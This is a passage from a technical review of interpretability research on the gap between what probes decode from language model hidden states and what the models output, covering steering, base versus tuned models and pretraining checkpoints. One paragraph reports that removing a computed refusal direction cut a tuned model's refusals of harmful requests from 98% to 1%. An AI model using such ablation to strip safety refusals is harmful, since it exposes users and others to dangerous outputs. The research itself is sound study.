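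At step 8,000, the same method repaired 56 errors but lowered accuracy on all prompts from 0.255 to 0.238, so it must have made more than 56 correct answers wrong. This happens when the probe is wrong about a prompt that the model had answered correctly. Counting only the repaired errors would have made the method look modestly successful at this checkpoint.

Steering towards the true answer already worked well at step 8,000, so the layers after the intervention could turn a corrected hidden state into a correct answer. The problem was that the probe often chose the wrong target. Steering towards the probe's answer is the same as steering towards the true answer when the probe is right, so the two methods can differ only on prompts where it is wrong. True-answer steering repaired 183 more errors, so the probe was wrong on at least 183 of the 298. At the last checkpoint, the same calculation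 gives at least 67 of 271. Better targets therefore probably explain part of the improvement. Ravulapalli and Chadha could not say how much, because they had saved only totals and had steered at different layers in different checkpoints.

Between step 8,000 and the last checkpoint of Pythia-6.9B, the share of errors repaired rose from 46% to 87% with steering toward the true answer and from 16% to 55% with steering toward the probe's answer. So in this larger model, the later layers' response to steering seems to have changed as well.

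None of this shows that the unmodified model uses the direction. Steering shows how the later layers respond to an altered hidden state, and adding a vector half as long as the hidden state may produce one far outside the model's normal range. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) cites earlier work in which steering acted through "dormant pathways", which can affect the output but are disconnected from where the information appears to be stored.

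The repairs also don't explain why the model was wrong. Ravulapalli and colleagues ruled out one explanation, that the later layers respond less to the relevant direction on prompts the model gets wrong. They calculated how much a small change along the direction would affect the output, and found that the output was no less sensitive on errors than on correct answers. They did not find another explanation.

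### When steering fails to correct errors

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, reported a much less encouraging result on medical triage. They gave Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct 400 patient messages, of which 144 described a hazard that needed action. The model caught 65 of the hazards (45.1%), but a probe on its hidden states separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 98.2%.

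They tried four ways of making a model act on this information. One used a different model, Steerling-8B, which has a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts whose values a user can set. Another used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state into many features. They found 3,695 features associated with hazards and fixed the 20 strongest at the levels typical of hazards the model had caught. The last two methods, activation patching and a "truthfulness separator vector", added a vector to the hidden state.

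| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random concepts set to zero (Steerling-8B) | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Hazard features from the sparse autoencoder | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
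| Separator vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

The best result would raise the number of hazards caught from 65 to 80 out of 144. The table also leaves out the 256 harmless messages, where steering could cause false alarms.

The methods did poorly at repairing the model, but this is weaker evidence that its output doesn't use what the probe reads. None of them steered along the probe's own direction. Activation patching and the separator vector both used the mean difference between hazards the model had caught and hazards it had missed, at neighbouring layers, so they are nearly the same method. This vector had a cosine similarity of only 0.50 with the direction that separates hazardous from harmless messages (1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle). The steering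 strengths were absolute lengths, and the net benefit was still growing at the largest one tested.

The sparse autoencoder result is also hard to interpret because changing random features had no effect either, so the intervention may have been too weak to affect any answer. Basu and colleagues instead suggest that later layers compensated for the change. In Steerling-8B, the best results among the fixed settings came from setting the hazard concepts to zero, which should have made hazards harder to detect. Together with the similar result for random concepts, this suggests that the corrections came from disturbing the model in general.

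The gap is also smaller than it looks. Basu and colleagues searched the model's replies for phrases such as "call your doctor", so they missed advice worded in the third person. A refined search raised the share of hazards caught to 72.9%. The probe's AUROC and the share of hazards caught measure different things, so the difference between them is not a meaningful percentage. The probe also scored 96.4% at the first layer, where it may have relied mostly on the words in the message.

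Another possible shortcut is recognizing who wrote each message. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient encounters. A classifier that could only tell which messages physicians had written would separate hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of about 83%.

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports a better-controlled case in which steering failed. It studied medical exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these errors from other errors with 71.6% accuracy, though always guessing the more common class would give 66.7%. None of 29 steering set-ups improved the model's answers. The same code could steer the model towards refusing requests, so the method itself worked.

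Liu also erased the direction from the hidden states, which lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. Erasing random directions made almost no difference. The model therefore seems to depend on something along this direction, even though pushing along it doesn't correct errors. Liu attributes this failure to the direction's heavy overlap with the computation needed to answer the question, which means a push also disturbs that computation.

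An intervention can also fail because the probe is weak. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) ablated directions associated with changing answers in three models. Removing the directions whose probes scored 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing the one whose probe scored 0.778 reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Even the lowest-scoring probe beat chance by a statistically significant margin. Three models are too few to establish a probe score above which ablation works.

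### Why the best probe can be a poor steering direction

A probe is trained to separate the classes as cleanly as possible, so it may use numbers that have nothing to do with the property. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, x = s + n and y = n, where s is 1 for true statements and 0 for false ones, and n is noise. The best probe computes x − y, which cancels the noise and recovers s exactly. But the means of the two classes differ only in x. If the later layers use x to produce the output, a push of length 1 along the mean difference moves x by 1, while a push of the same length along the probe's direction moves x by only 0.71 and also changes y.

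*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* measured this effect in three instruction-tuned models. It used a series of directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how the hidden states vary within each class and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for the noise, as x − y does in the example. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of means. The study steered along each direction until it had changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by a fixed amount, so no direction could win simply by disturbing the model more.

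The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference of means scored only 0.60 to 0.89 as a probe. But the difference of means was better for steering truthfulness, and the best probe had only 21% to 64% of its effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference of means, and directions between the two steered better than either. That advantage shrank or disappeared when the study used the same texts for probing and steering. The study computed these probes from a formula, so the results may not hold exactly for trained logistic regressions.

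The study also steered the models towards "unknown" on trivia questions. On questions where the model's wrong answers varied from sample to sample, this increased refusals by 18 to 44 percentage points, compared with 1 to 9 for a random direction. But it corrected only 3% to 11% of the errors on questions where a correct answer had appeared in at least one sample, about as many as a random direction did.

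Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, approached the same problem by breaking a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into features. The features the probe relied on and those the model relied on overlapped by only about 12%. Removing shared features changed up to 27% of the model's outputs. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%.

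### Separate directions for knowing and saying

The direction a probe finds for a property may also differ from the direction for the model's decision to state it. Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026), in *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, tested this with mathematics problems, some of them unsolvable. One problem asked for the number of licence plates with two different letters, then required the two letters to be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered with a number, even though a probe on its hidden states indicated that the problem was unsolvable.

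They trained two probes for each of seven models. The knowledge probe predicted whether the problem was solvable, and the verbalization probe predicted whether the model's response treated it as solvable. The two probes' directions had cosine similarities between 0.255 and 0.647, so they were related but distinct. The verbalization probe was more accurate in every model. Its task was easier because both probes read hidden states from the response, where the model may already have begun to say whether the problem was solvable.

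In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, steering along these directions changed what the model said, but indiscriminately. Steering strongly along the verbalization direction, or along the two directions combined, raised the share of solvable problems that the model declared unsolvable from about 1% to between 60% and 80%. Xiros and colleagues then steered only at tokens where the knowledge probe classified the problem as unsolvable. This kept false alarms low, and the model still recognised more of the unsolvable problems. The combined direction worked best in this model, but the knowledge direction alone worked better in the larger Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

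The same interventions did not make Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 4 31B declare problems unsolvable more often, even though the probes detected the change in their hidden states. So a direction that a probe can read need not control the model's output, even if the probe was trained specifically on what the model says. The experiment steered only along the two probe directions and their combination, so it does not show whether steering in a random direction would also have made Qwen declare solvable problems unsolvable.

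### Interpreting the four combinations

| | Steering changes the output as intended | Steering does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Decodable** | The later layers can act on the property, though they may not normally do so | The output may not use the property, or the direction, layer or strength may be wrong |
| **Not decodable** | The probe may be too weak, or the steering vector may carry something else | The model may lack the information, or both tests may be too weak |

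If a property can be decoded from a layer and steering there corrects the output, the later layers can express that property. This is evidence against the explanation that the architecture cannot carry the information from that layer to the answer. It does not show whether pretraining or post-training left the information unused. Steering should improve accuracy on all items, and do so more than steering in a random direction, as it did at the last checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B.

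If a property is decodable but steering fails, the next step is to steer towards the true answer. If that also fails, the problem lies in the intervention or in how the later layers respond to it. In DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, for example, steering towards the true answer repaired only 18% of errors, but in a separate test, restating the probe's answer in the prompt raised accuracy from 0.279 to 0.687. The model could use the decoded information, but adding a vector at that layer was a poor way to supply it. A failed steering test is therefore weak evidence that the architecture is at fault.

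Steering can also succeed when decoding fails. Nadaf tested 12 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital, on six models. The steering vector was the average hidden state on prompts with worked examples minus the average on prompts without them. The decoder was the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to the hidden states of earlier layers. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, 58 were both steerable and decodable, 10 only steerable, 3 only decodable and 1 neither. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, steering produced the right capital 88% of the time, but the logit lens placed it among the ten most likely tokens for at most 5.6% of countries.

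In five of the ten cases where steering worked but the logit lens didn't find the answer, a more flexible probe did. In the other five, the steering vector may have carried an instruction such as "name the capital" rather than the answer, which later layers then computed. The decoder and the steering vector would then concern different properties, so their results would not conflict.

When neither test succeeds, the simplest explanation is that the model does not represent the property. The probe for Pythia-410M stayed near chance, so steering towards its answer had no reliable target. If a model does not represent the property, there is no gap between representation and output for training or architecture to explain.

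## Checking whether base models already have the gap

Steering could often correct Pythia-1.4B's errors. Pythia-1.4B is a base model, so post-training cannot have caused its gap. Tests for a gap in other base models need to account for what pretraining rewards and whether the model treats the prompt as a question.

### What next-token training rewards

During pretraining, the loss on each token is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the text. Suppose many texts answer the same question, and 70% of them give a popular error while 30% give the right answer. If the model gives the error probability q and the right answer 1 − q, its average loss is

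L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q).

The slope of this function is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero at q = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61. A model that gave the right answer a probability of 0.9 would have a loss of 1.64, and training would push it back towards the error. The same holds for any number of possible continuations. If p is their distribution in the text and q is the model's distribution, then

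average loss = H(p) + D(p‖q),

where H(p) is the uncertainty in the text itself, which the model can't reduce, and D(p‖q) measures how far the model's distribution is from the text's. D is zero only when the two are identical.

Neither term depends on which answer is true or on what the hidden states contain. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, it will be wrong every time. If it samples, it will be right 30% of the time. A probe on the same hidden states could still be right every time.

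A base model's hidden states might encode the right answer because it helps the model predict other texts. Suppose 80% of the texts are forum posts, which give a common error 85% of the time, and 20% are textbooks, which give it 10% of the time. The overall share of errors is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.70. The best predictor gives the error a probability of 0.85 in a forum post, 0.10 in a textbook and 0.70 when nothing indicates the source. To do this, it has to represent both answers and which one a textbook would usually give. A probe trained on true and false answers may therefore detect the answer a textbook would give, and it would work equally well as long as the textbooks are right.

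This argument explains a gap only where the training text is often wrong. In the name-matching task, the prompt supplies the right word, so a model that predicted sensible continuations as well as possible would give it. The model's mistakes there mean it has not fully learned to predict such text. Getting better at prediction should correct those mistakes, but it would make a model repeat errors that are common in the training text more reliably.

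### Putting the question to a base model

A base model asked which of two sentences is grammatical may continue with a third sentence or another exam question. This counts as a wrong answer even if the model's hidden states separate the two sentences perfectly. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, cite an argument by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy (2023) that such failures come from the demands of the task. Answering the question requires following instructions, which a model may be unable to do even if it has learned the grammar.

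One remedy is to give the base model and its tuned version the same plain-text prompt with a few worked examples. The examples show the base model what to do, and any difference between the scores must come from training. But the tuned model is not in its usual chat format, which may lower its score. The examples could also shrink the gap by making a popular error less likely, because a series of correct answers resembles a textbook more than a forum post.

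Another remedy is to compare the probabilities the model assigns to the candidate answers, without having it write anything. The model then can't fail by changing the subject. However, this measures which candidate gets the highest probability, and a user may never see that difference in the model's replies.

Researchers can also run the tuned model in its chat template, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. This run is closer to what users get, but it differs from the base model's run in both training and format. Comparing it with the tuned model's plain-text run shows how much the template contributes.

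### Listing words and judging them

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, tested Qwen2.5-7B with a shared prompt and a separate run in the chat template. Each of 240 items had a list of 15 English words and a rule, such as "contains a double letter". In one task the model had to list every word that fitted the rule. In the other it judged each word separately, answering yes or no. They scored both tasks by F1, which for a list is

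F1 = 2 × (fitting words listed) / (words listed + words that fit).

Across the instruction-tuned models tested, scores were higher for judging than for listing. Post-training may cause this gap by rewarding short, decisive answers, which teaches models to stop listing too early. If so, the base model should list more of the fitting words than the instruction-tuned version.

| Model and prompt | Average words listed | Listing F1 | Estimated F1 for random words | Judging F1 | Judging minus listing |
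|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, plain text with three examples | 8.50 | 0.384 | 0.41 | 0.521 | 0.138 |
| Tuned, same prompt | 6.78 | 0.382 | 0.38 | 0.499 | 0.117 |
| Tuned, chat template | 5.49 | 0.417 | 0.34 | 0.516 | 0.100 |

The base model and the tuned model listed words equally well under the same prompt. The base model listed 74% more words than the average of 4.89 that fitted each rule, so its errors did not come from stopping early. The tuned model had the smallest gap in its own chat template. The base model often invented further examples after its answer, so Chen and colleagues cut its output at the first of these. When they instead scored only the first line of each answer, the tuned model's score under the shared prompt fell to 0.374 and the base model's stayed at 0.384. They conclude that instruction tuning is not the source of the problem.

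The estimates for random words, which give the approximate F1 for choosing the same average number of words at random from the 15, suggest a weaker conclusion. Under the shared prompt, neither model did clearly better than these estimates, and their judging scores were barely above the roughly 0.49 a model would get by answering yes to every word. Two models that both fail to follow a prompt will get similar scores whatever tuning has done to them. Under the study's main prompt, the tuned model's judging score was 0.657, about 0.16 higher than under the shared prompt. That difference is larger than any gap in the table.

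Rewording the request can change the result by more than the difference between the base and tuned models. When Chen and colleagues worded the listing task four ways for the tuned Qwen2.5-14B, its F1 ranged from 0.460 to 0.572.

The experiment found no sign that tuning widened the gap, but it is weak evidence that the base model had the same problem. Although Qwen2.5-7B is a base model, it may have seen instruction data during pretraining. The experiment also compared two kinds of output without using a probe, so it can't show what the hidden states contained.

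### Grammar in 101 languages

Chen and Jumelet compared base and tuned models from six families on MultiBLiMP, a set of 121,305 sentence pairs in 101 languages. The sentences in each pair differ only in one word's ending, as in "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". The direct test checks whether the model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. In the question test, the model must say which sentence is grammatical by answering 1 or 2. Chen and Jumelet call the difference in accuracy between the two tests the "inarticulate gap".

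The direct test suits a base model well because pretraining teaches it to assign probabilities to text. The question test is much less like pretraining. The table gives the Gemma 3 models' average accuracy across all 101 languages, in percent, and the gap in percentage points.

| Model | Direct test | Question test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B base | 77.34 | 49.58 | 27.76 |
| 1B tuned | 67.98 | 54.66 | 13.32 |
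| 27B base | 84.17 | 73.17 | 11.00 |
| 27B tuned | 79.46 | 74.02 | 5.44 |

In the seven languages with the most text on the web, the base models' gap fell from 47.3 points at 1B to 7.0 at 27B. The tuned models' gap fell from 22.8 to 3.8 points.

Chen and Jumelet treat the base models' gap as a baseline for the mismatch between the two test formats. They are clearly right to do this for the 1B base model, which did no better than guessing on the question test, because any model that knew some grammar but could not understand the question would have a similar gap. The 27B base model answered 73% of the questions correctly, so it could often do the task, but it still had a gap of 11 points.

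At both sizes, the tuned model has a smaller gap than the base model, mainly because it did worse on the direct test. At 1B, tuning lowered accuracy on the direct test by 9.4 points and raised it on the question test by 5.1. At 27B, it lowered accuracy on the direct test by 4.7 points and raised it on the question test by 0.9. Part of the drop on the direct test could be an effect of format, since that test gave the base models bare sentences and the tuned models the same sentences inside a chat template.

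Languages with a larger gap in the base model also tended to have a larger gap in the tuned model. The rank correlation was 0.603, where 1 would mean the languages came in the same order in both. Chen and Jumelet take this as evidence that the difficulty arises in pretraining. But some correlation would appear even if the two gaps had different causes. If a model scores close to 50% on the direct test in a language, it has little knowledge that its answers could fail to express, so the gap will be small both before and after tuning. In languages with more training text, both models have more knowledge and so can have a larger gap.

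The gap differs far more between the six families than between most base models and their tuned versions. Among the largest models in each family, Llama 3 8B had the widest gap both before tuning (26.4 points) and after (21.9). Gemma 4 31B had the smallest both before (1.2) and after (−6.2). The negative gap means that the tuned model did better on the question test than on the direct test.

Qwen 3 8B is a clear exception. Its gap was only 2.1 points in the base version but 27.5 in the tuned version. Tuning raised its accuracy on the direct test from 72.2% to 78.2%, while its accuracy on the question test fell from 70.2% to 50.7%. A model that always gave the same number would score about 50%, because Chen and Jumelet balanced the position of the grammatical sentence. Tuning may have stopped this model from expressing what it knew, or the required answer format may have caused its errors.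 The averages don't show which explanation is right, but they do show that a model with a small gap before tuning can have a large one afterward.

Both tests measure outputs, so this study doesn't compare representation with output either. It shows that a base model's probabilities can contain knowledge that its answers to questions don't express.

### Following the gap through pretraining

Ravulapalli and Chadha avoided much of the format problem in their name-matching task. Each prompt ended with "The task for [name] is:", which a base model only has to continue. They took the highest-scoring of 25 candidate words as the answer, so a model couldn't be marked wrong for writing about something else. They also gave every checkpoint the same kind of prompt, so differences between checkpoints can't be due to a change in format.

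The analysis had two implementations that shared no code. The second used a layer chosen once and tested the probe and the output on the same trials at every public checkpoint. On Pythia-1.4B, its final accuracies were 0.972 for the probe and 0.610 for the output. At the last checkpoint, the probe found the right word in 95.3% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with 16.7% for guessing among the six words in the prompt. For Pythia-410M, the gap grew by an estimated 0.058 for every tenfold increase in training, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.051 to 0.143, so it may not have grown.

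The size of the gap depends heavily on the test, so the figures of 0.972 and 0.610 shouldn't be taken as fixed properties of the model. In the steering experiments, the last checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B answered 32% of prompts correctly, about half the rate in the second implementation. When Ravulapalli and Chadha fixed the probe at a middle layer, its final accuracy was between 0.65 and 0.71 in the Pythia models with at least 1 billion parameters.

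The results show that the gap widened during training, but not that the hidden states began to represent the answer before the output began to express it. Ravulapalli and Chadha had decided in advance to test for such a delay. They estimated that the two starting points differed by a factor of about 1.15 in training steps, with a confidence interval that included 1 (no difference). The probe already did better than chance at the first checkpoint, so they could not observe when it began to improve.

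In another set of 400 trials per checkpoint, the model made 330 errors at step 1,000, and the probe was right on 75 of them. At step 143,000, the model made 272 errors, and the probe was right on 225. Most of those 225 errors were not near misses, since in 147 of them the model gave the right word less than a one-in-six chance among the words in the prompt.

The output did improve in a way that accuracy alone doesn't show. In a separate test, Ravulapalli and Chadha looked at each checkpoint's errors and measured how far the logit of the wrong word it chose was above the right word's. The median difference fell from 2.94 at step 1,000 to 1.63 at the end, which means the wrong word went from being about 19 times as likely as the right one to about 5 times as likely. The two checkpoints made different errors, so these figures compare typical errors rather than the same prompts over time.

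Common errors in the training text can't explain this gap, because the researchers paired names and words at random in every trial. During pretraining, the answer seems to have become easy to decode before the model became good at using it. The results don't show whether longer training would have closed the gap or whether the network was unable to close it.

### When the output layer lags behind

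Early in pretraining, a gap can appear because the output layer is itself still learning. A token's logit is ℓ = h·w, where h is the final hidden state and w is the list of weights for that token in the output layer. Training changes both h and w, so between two checkpoints the logit changes by

Δℓ = Δh·w + h·Δw + Δh·Δw.

The first term comes from the hidden state, the second from the output layer and the third from both changing together. Any of the three can make a model start giving the right answer.

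He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, separated these effects by keeping a hidden state fixed and applying the output layer from another checkpoint. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B's hidden state at step 1,000 favoured "is" with the output layer from the same checkpoint, but "are" with the one from the end of training.

They also trained probes to detect whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural. In Pythia-6.9B, a probe was close to perfect by step 512, less than 0.4% of the way through pretraining. At that point, the model's choice between the singular and plural verb was no better than chance. A probe that used only the words of the prompt also stayed near chance, so the words alone don't explain the first probe's accuracy.

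On ordinary text, the output layer clearly lagged behind the hidden states. When He and colleagues applied Pythia-1B's output layer from step 1,000 to its hidden states from step 256, the average next-token loss fell by 1.50, in the same units as the 0.61 and 1.64 in the example of the popular error. For hidden states from step 512, it fell by 0.15. Later output layers still helped after they rotated them to account for differences in orientation between checkpoints.

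The evidence from singular and plural verbs is less clear. For Pythia-6.9B at step 512, none of the output layers from other intermediate checkpoints did better than chance, so the hidden states must also have needed to change before the model could choose the right verb. For Pythia-1B at step 1,000, using the output layer from the end of training raised accuracy from 0.800 to 0.925. But accuracy was only 0.566 after He and colleagues rotated that layer to match the one from step 1,000 as closely as possible. The gain therefore depended on the layer's orientation, which makes it weak evidence that the output layer alone was holding the model back.

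He and colleagues tested whether the output layer's learning speed affects the gap by training models with 31 million parameters from the same starting weights and on the same text. Three of the models differed only in the output layer's learning rate, which controls the size of each update. One used the normal rate, one a quarter of that rate, and one four times that rate. They used a probe to predict the next token's frequency class (how common the token is) and compared the probe's accuracy with the model's own on the same classes.

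The early gap was larger when the output layer learned more slowly. The gap closed by step 1,024 at the normal and fast learning rates and by step 2,048 at the slow rate. All the models' final losses were within 0.06 of each other, so faster learning in the output layer mattered mostly at the start.

This experiment changed the gap without changing the architecture, so it is more direct evidence that training affects the gap than a comparison of checkpoints is. But He and colleagues trained only one model in each condition, and the models were very small. The output layer held about 42% of their parameters, compared with about 10% in Pythia-1B. Changing the output layer's learning rate also changed the hidden states, because all the layers train together.

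An output layer that lags behind the hidden states during training is unlikely to explain the gap in the fully trained Pythia-1.4B. He et al. found that later in training, each checkpoint's hidden states worked best with its own output layer or that of a neighbouring checkpoint, and that the output caught up with the probe on several tasks. In the name-matching task, the gap grew during pretraining. Ravulapalli and Chadha also found no sign that, at the last checkpoint, a decoder trained on the final hidden state did better on the model's errors than one trained on the logits. The final base checkpoint is therefore the better one to compare with a tuned version, because an early checkpoint may have a gap that further pretraining would have closed.

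### What a gap in a base model rules out

A gap in a base model is evidence against post-training as the cause only if the model could do the task and had seen no instruction examples in pretraining. Pythia-1.4B's result on name matching is the strongest case of those above, because the prompt was easy to continue, the answer came from a fixed set of candidates, and, in the second implementation, the probe found the right answer in nearly all the cases the model got wrong.

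A tuned model may not inherit its base model's gap. Tuning could close the gap on some questions and open it on others while the average stayed the same. Chen and Jumelet tracked individual sentence pairs through the tuning of Gemma 4 31B and found changes in both directions. On the direct test, 14.5% of pairs went from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right. The average alone would show only a loss of 11.6 points. To test whether a gap is inherited, researchers need to check whether the tuned model fails on the questions where the base model's hidden states contained the answer.

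Pretraining and architecture both remain possible causes. If common misconceptions in the training text cause the gap, it should be largest on questions that text usually answers wrongly, and it should shrink when the prompt resembles a reliable source. Researchers can check the first prediction only for models whose training text is public.

A small gap can also mean that the model knows little. In the languages with the least text on the web, the smallest and largest tuned Gemma 3 models had gaps of only about 4 or 5 points. Chen and Jumelet attribute this to the models' accuracy on the direct test, which was already close to chance.

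## Comparing base models with their instruction-tuned versions

Researchers can see how tuning changed a gap by running the same test on a base model and its tuned version. Tuning may have changed what a probe can decode, what the model says, or both.

### The paired design

Let P be the probe's accuracy and O the accuracy of the model's output. The gap is G = P − O, and tuning changes it by

ΔG = ΔP − ΔO,

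where Δ means the tuned model's score minus the base model's. Suppose a base model has P = 0.90 and O = 0.70, a gap of 0.20. The gap grows to 0.30 if tuning lowers the output's accuracy to 0.60, and it grows by the same amount if tuning raises the probe's accuracy to 1.00. Users get worse answers in the first case and equally good ones in the second. If both scores fall by 0.10, the gap stays at 0.20 even though the model has got worse. A study therefore has to report both terms.

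Both models should get the same items, so that an unusually easy or hard set affects them about equally. Researchers can put a confidence interval around ΔG by resampling the items many times and recomputing all four scores each time.

The choice of layer can bias the comparison. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) examined seven base models and their tuned versions for signs of moral categories such as fairness. It found all the categories linearly separable in every base model, though its minimum standard was an AUROC of only 0.55. It then measured each tuned model at the layer where its base model had scored highest. Holding the layer fixed prevents a shift to another layer from being mistaken for a change in strength, but it also favours the base model. For example, if the true accuracy is 0.80 at all 32 layers of both models and each measurement has an independent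 random error of about 0.03, the base model's best layer will score about 0.86, while the tuned model will score about 0.80 at that layer. Tuning would then appear to lower accuracy by 0.06 even though it had no effect. Choosing the layer on separate data avoids this bias, and a second comparison at each model's own best layer shows whether the information has moved.

The third quantity to compare is the steering effect, because tuning can change how strongly a representation affects the output without changing how well a probe decodes it. Researchers should steer both models at the same strength relative to the length of their hidden states. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) shows that tuning can change effect sizes in either direction. It measured the effects of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between positions, on pairs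 of moral sentences. Tuning reduced the total effect by 48% in Llama-3.2-1B and increased it by 20% in Qwen2.5-14B, but each head's share of the effect changed little.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers can train a probe on the base model and apply it unchanged to the tuned one (a frozen probe), or train a new probe on each model (a refitted probe), depending on what they want to find out.

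Suppose true and false items lie one unit either side of zero along some direction in the base model's hidden states, with random noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. A probe along that direction classifies 84% of items correctly. If tuning rotates the direction by 60 degrees, the frozen probe detects only half the separation and its accuracy falls to 69%, but a probe refitted to the tuned model still gets 84%. If tuning halves the separation and leaves the direction alone, both probes get 69%. So a drop in the frozen probe's accuracy can mean that the information has moved or that it has weakened, and refitting the probe helps to tell which.

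Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a probe frozen on the base model with a refitted one on Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Code, a public series of checkpoints from a run that used reinforcement learning to reward working code. They used the name-matching task again. Over the run, the frozen probe's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.714, and the refitted probe's fell from 0.864 to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovers about half of the frozen probe's loss of 0.150. They caution that the figures don't divide the change neatly into rotation and lost information, since a linear probe can miss information that remains in another form.

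The choice of probe could determine whether the gap appears to narrow or widen. In the same run, the model's own accuracy fell from 0.590 to 0.510 on prompts with ten names. If the probe scores came from comparable prompts, the gap would narrow by 0.070 with the frozen probe and widen by 0.008 with the refitted one. The refitted probe is the right one for measuring the gap because the question is what the tuned model represents, regardless of where in the model it is represented.

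Even the refitted result is uncertain. Ravulapalli and Chadha report a statistically significant fall from 0.864 to 0.792, but elsewhere in the paper they report that a refitted probe showed no trend over this run, which is hard to reconcile with that fall. They have not yet published the run's raw data, so the loss of compatibility with the frozen probe is clearer than any loss of information.

### Truthfulness and refusal

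Frozen probes sometimes still work after tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with Meta's finished assistant, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and with a version that had received only supervised fine-tuning. They showed each model four labelled examples, then had it answer "TRUE" or "FALSE" to simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France". They computed a truthfulness direction from five sets of statements, as the difference between the mean activations for true and false statements, and tested it by using it to classify a sixth set. The table gives the accuracy in percent.

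| Test statements | Base probe on base model | Instruct probe on Instruct model | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and countries | 81.06 | 94.65 | 95.91 |
| Spanish–English translations | 97.16 | 95.18 | 98.94 |
| Inventors | 92.72 | 88.73 | 92.18 |
| Classes of animals | 97.20 | 98.75 | 96.46 |
| Chemical symbols | 92.02 | 96.18 | 95.13 |
| Mixed facts | 77.05 | 82.47 | 80.86 |

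A probe trained on the base model worked about as well on the tuned model as a probe trained on the tuned model itself. On statements about cities, the base model's probe scored 81% on the base model and 96% on the tuned one. Tuning therefore seems to have made the truth of those statements easier to decode along a direction that already existed in the base model. If the model's answers did not improve as much, tuning would have widened the gap between what the model represents and what it says, even if no answer got worse.

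The base model's direction also steered the tuned model about as well as the tuned model's own direction did. Du and colleagues scored each intervention by how far it moved the model between "TRUE" and "FALSE", where 1 is a complete switch. The tuned model's own direction scored between 0.62 and 0.88, and the base model's scored between 0.66 and 0.90.

They also copied hidden states between the models while each judged a statement. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Evidently, the tuned model's later layers can still use the base model's representations, but tuning has added new ones that the base model can't use.

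Refusal behaved differently. Du and colleagues computed each model's refusal direction as the average difference between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. They then removed a direction from the Instruct model's activations on harmful requests or added it on harmless ones. Without intervention, the Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own direction cut this to 1%, but removing the base model's left it at 95%. On harmless requests, adding its own direction raised refusals from 0% to 100%, while adding the base model's raised them only to 8%.

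The base model's direction did raise refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 85% in the version with only supervised fine-tuning. But it was weak even in the base model itself, where removing it lowered refusals of harmful requests only from 21% to 17%. The failure to transfer may therefore mean that the base model had no well-developed refusal mechanism.

These results make it unlikely that post-training damages a model's representation of whether a simple statement is true. They don't show how large the gap is between what a model represents and what it says, because Du and colleagues compared probes and steering but did not report how often each model answered correctly. Statements about well-known cities are also an easy test, and tuning could preserve the truth direction on these but still disturb it on questions that the model gets wrong.

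### Stated confidence in base models

Stated confidence is harder to reconcile with the view that pretraining already produces the gap, because earlier studies found that tuning makes models more overconfident. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miranda Miao and Lyle Ungar looked for the gap in base models. They tested the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common misconceptions.

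The researchers used one prompt that asked only for an answer and another that asked only how confident the model was, from 0 to 100, that it could answer correctly. A linear regression on hidden states from the first prompt predicted how often the model got a question right over 50 attempts. Another regression, on hidden states from the second prompt, predicted the confidence the model stated. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the first regression explained 55% of the variation in accuracy on new data, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

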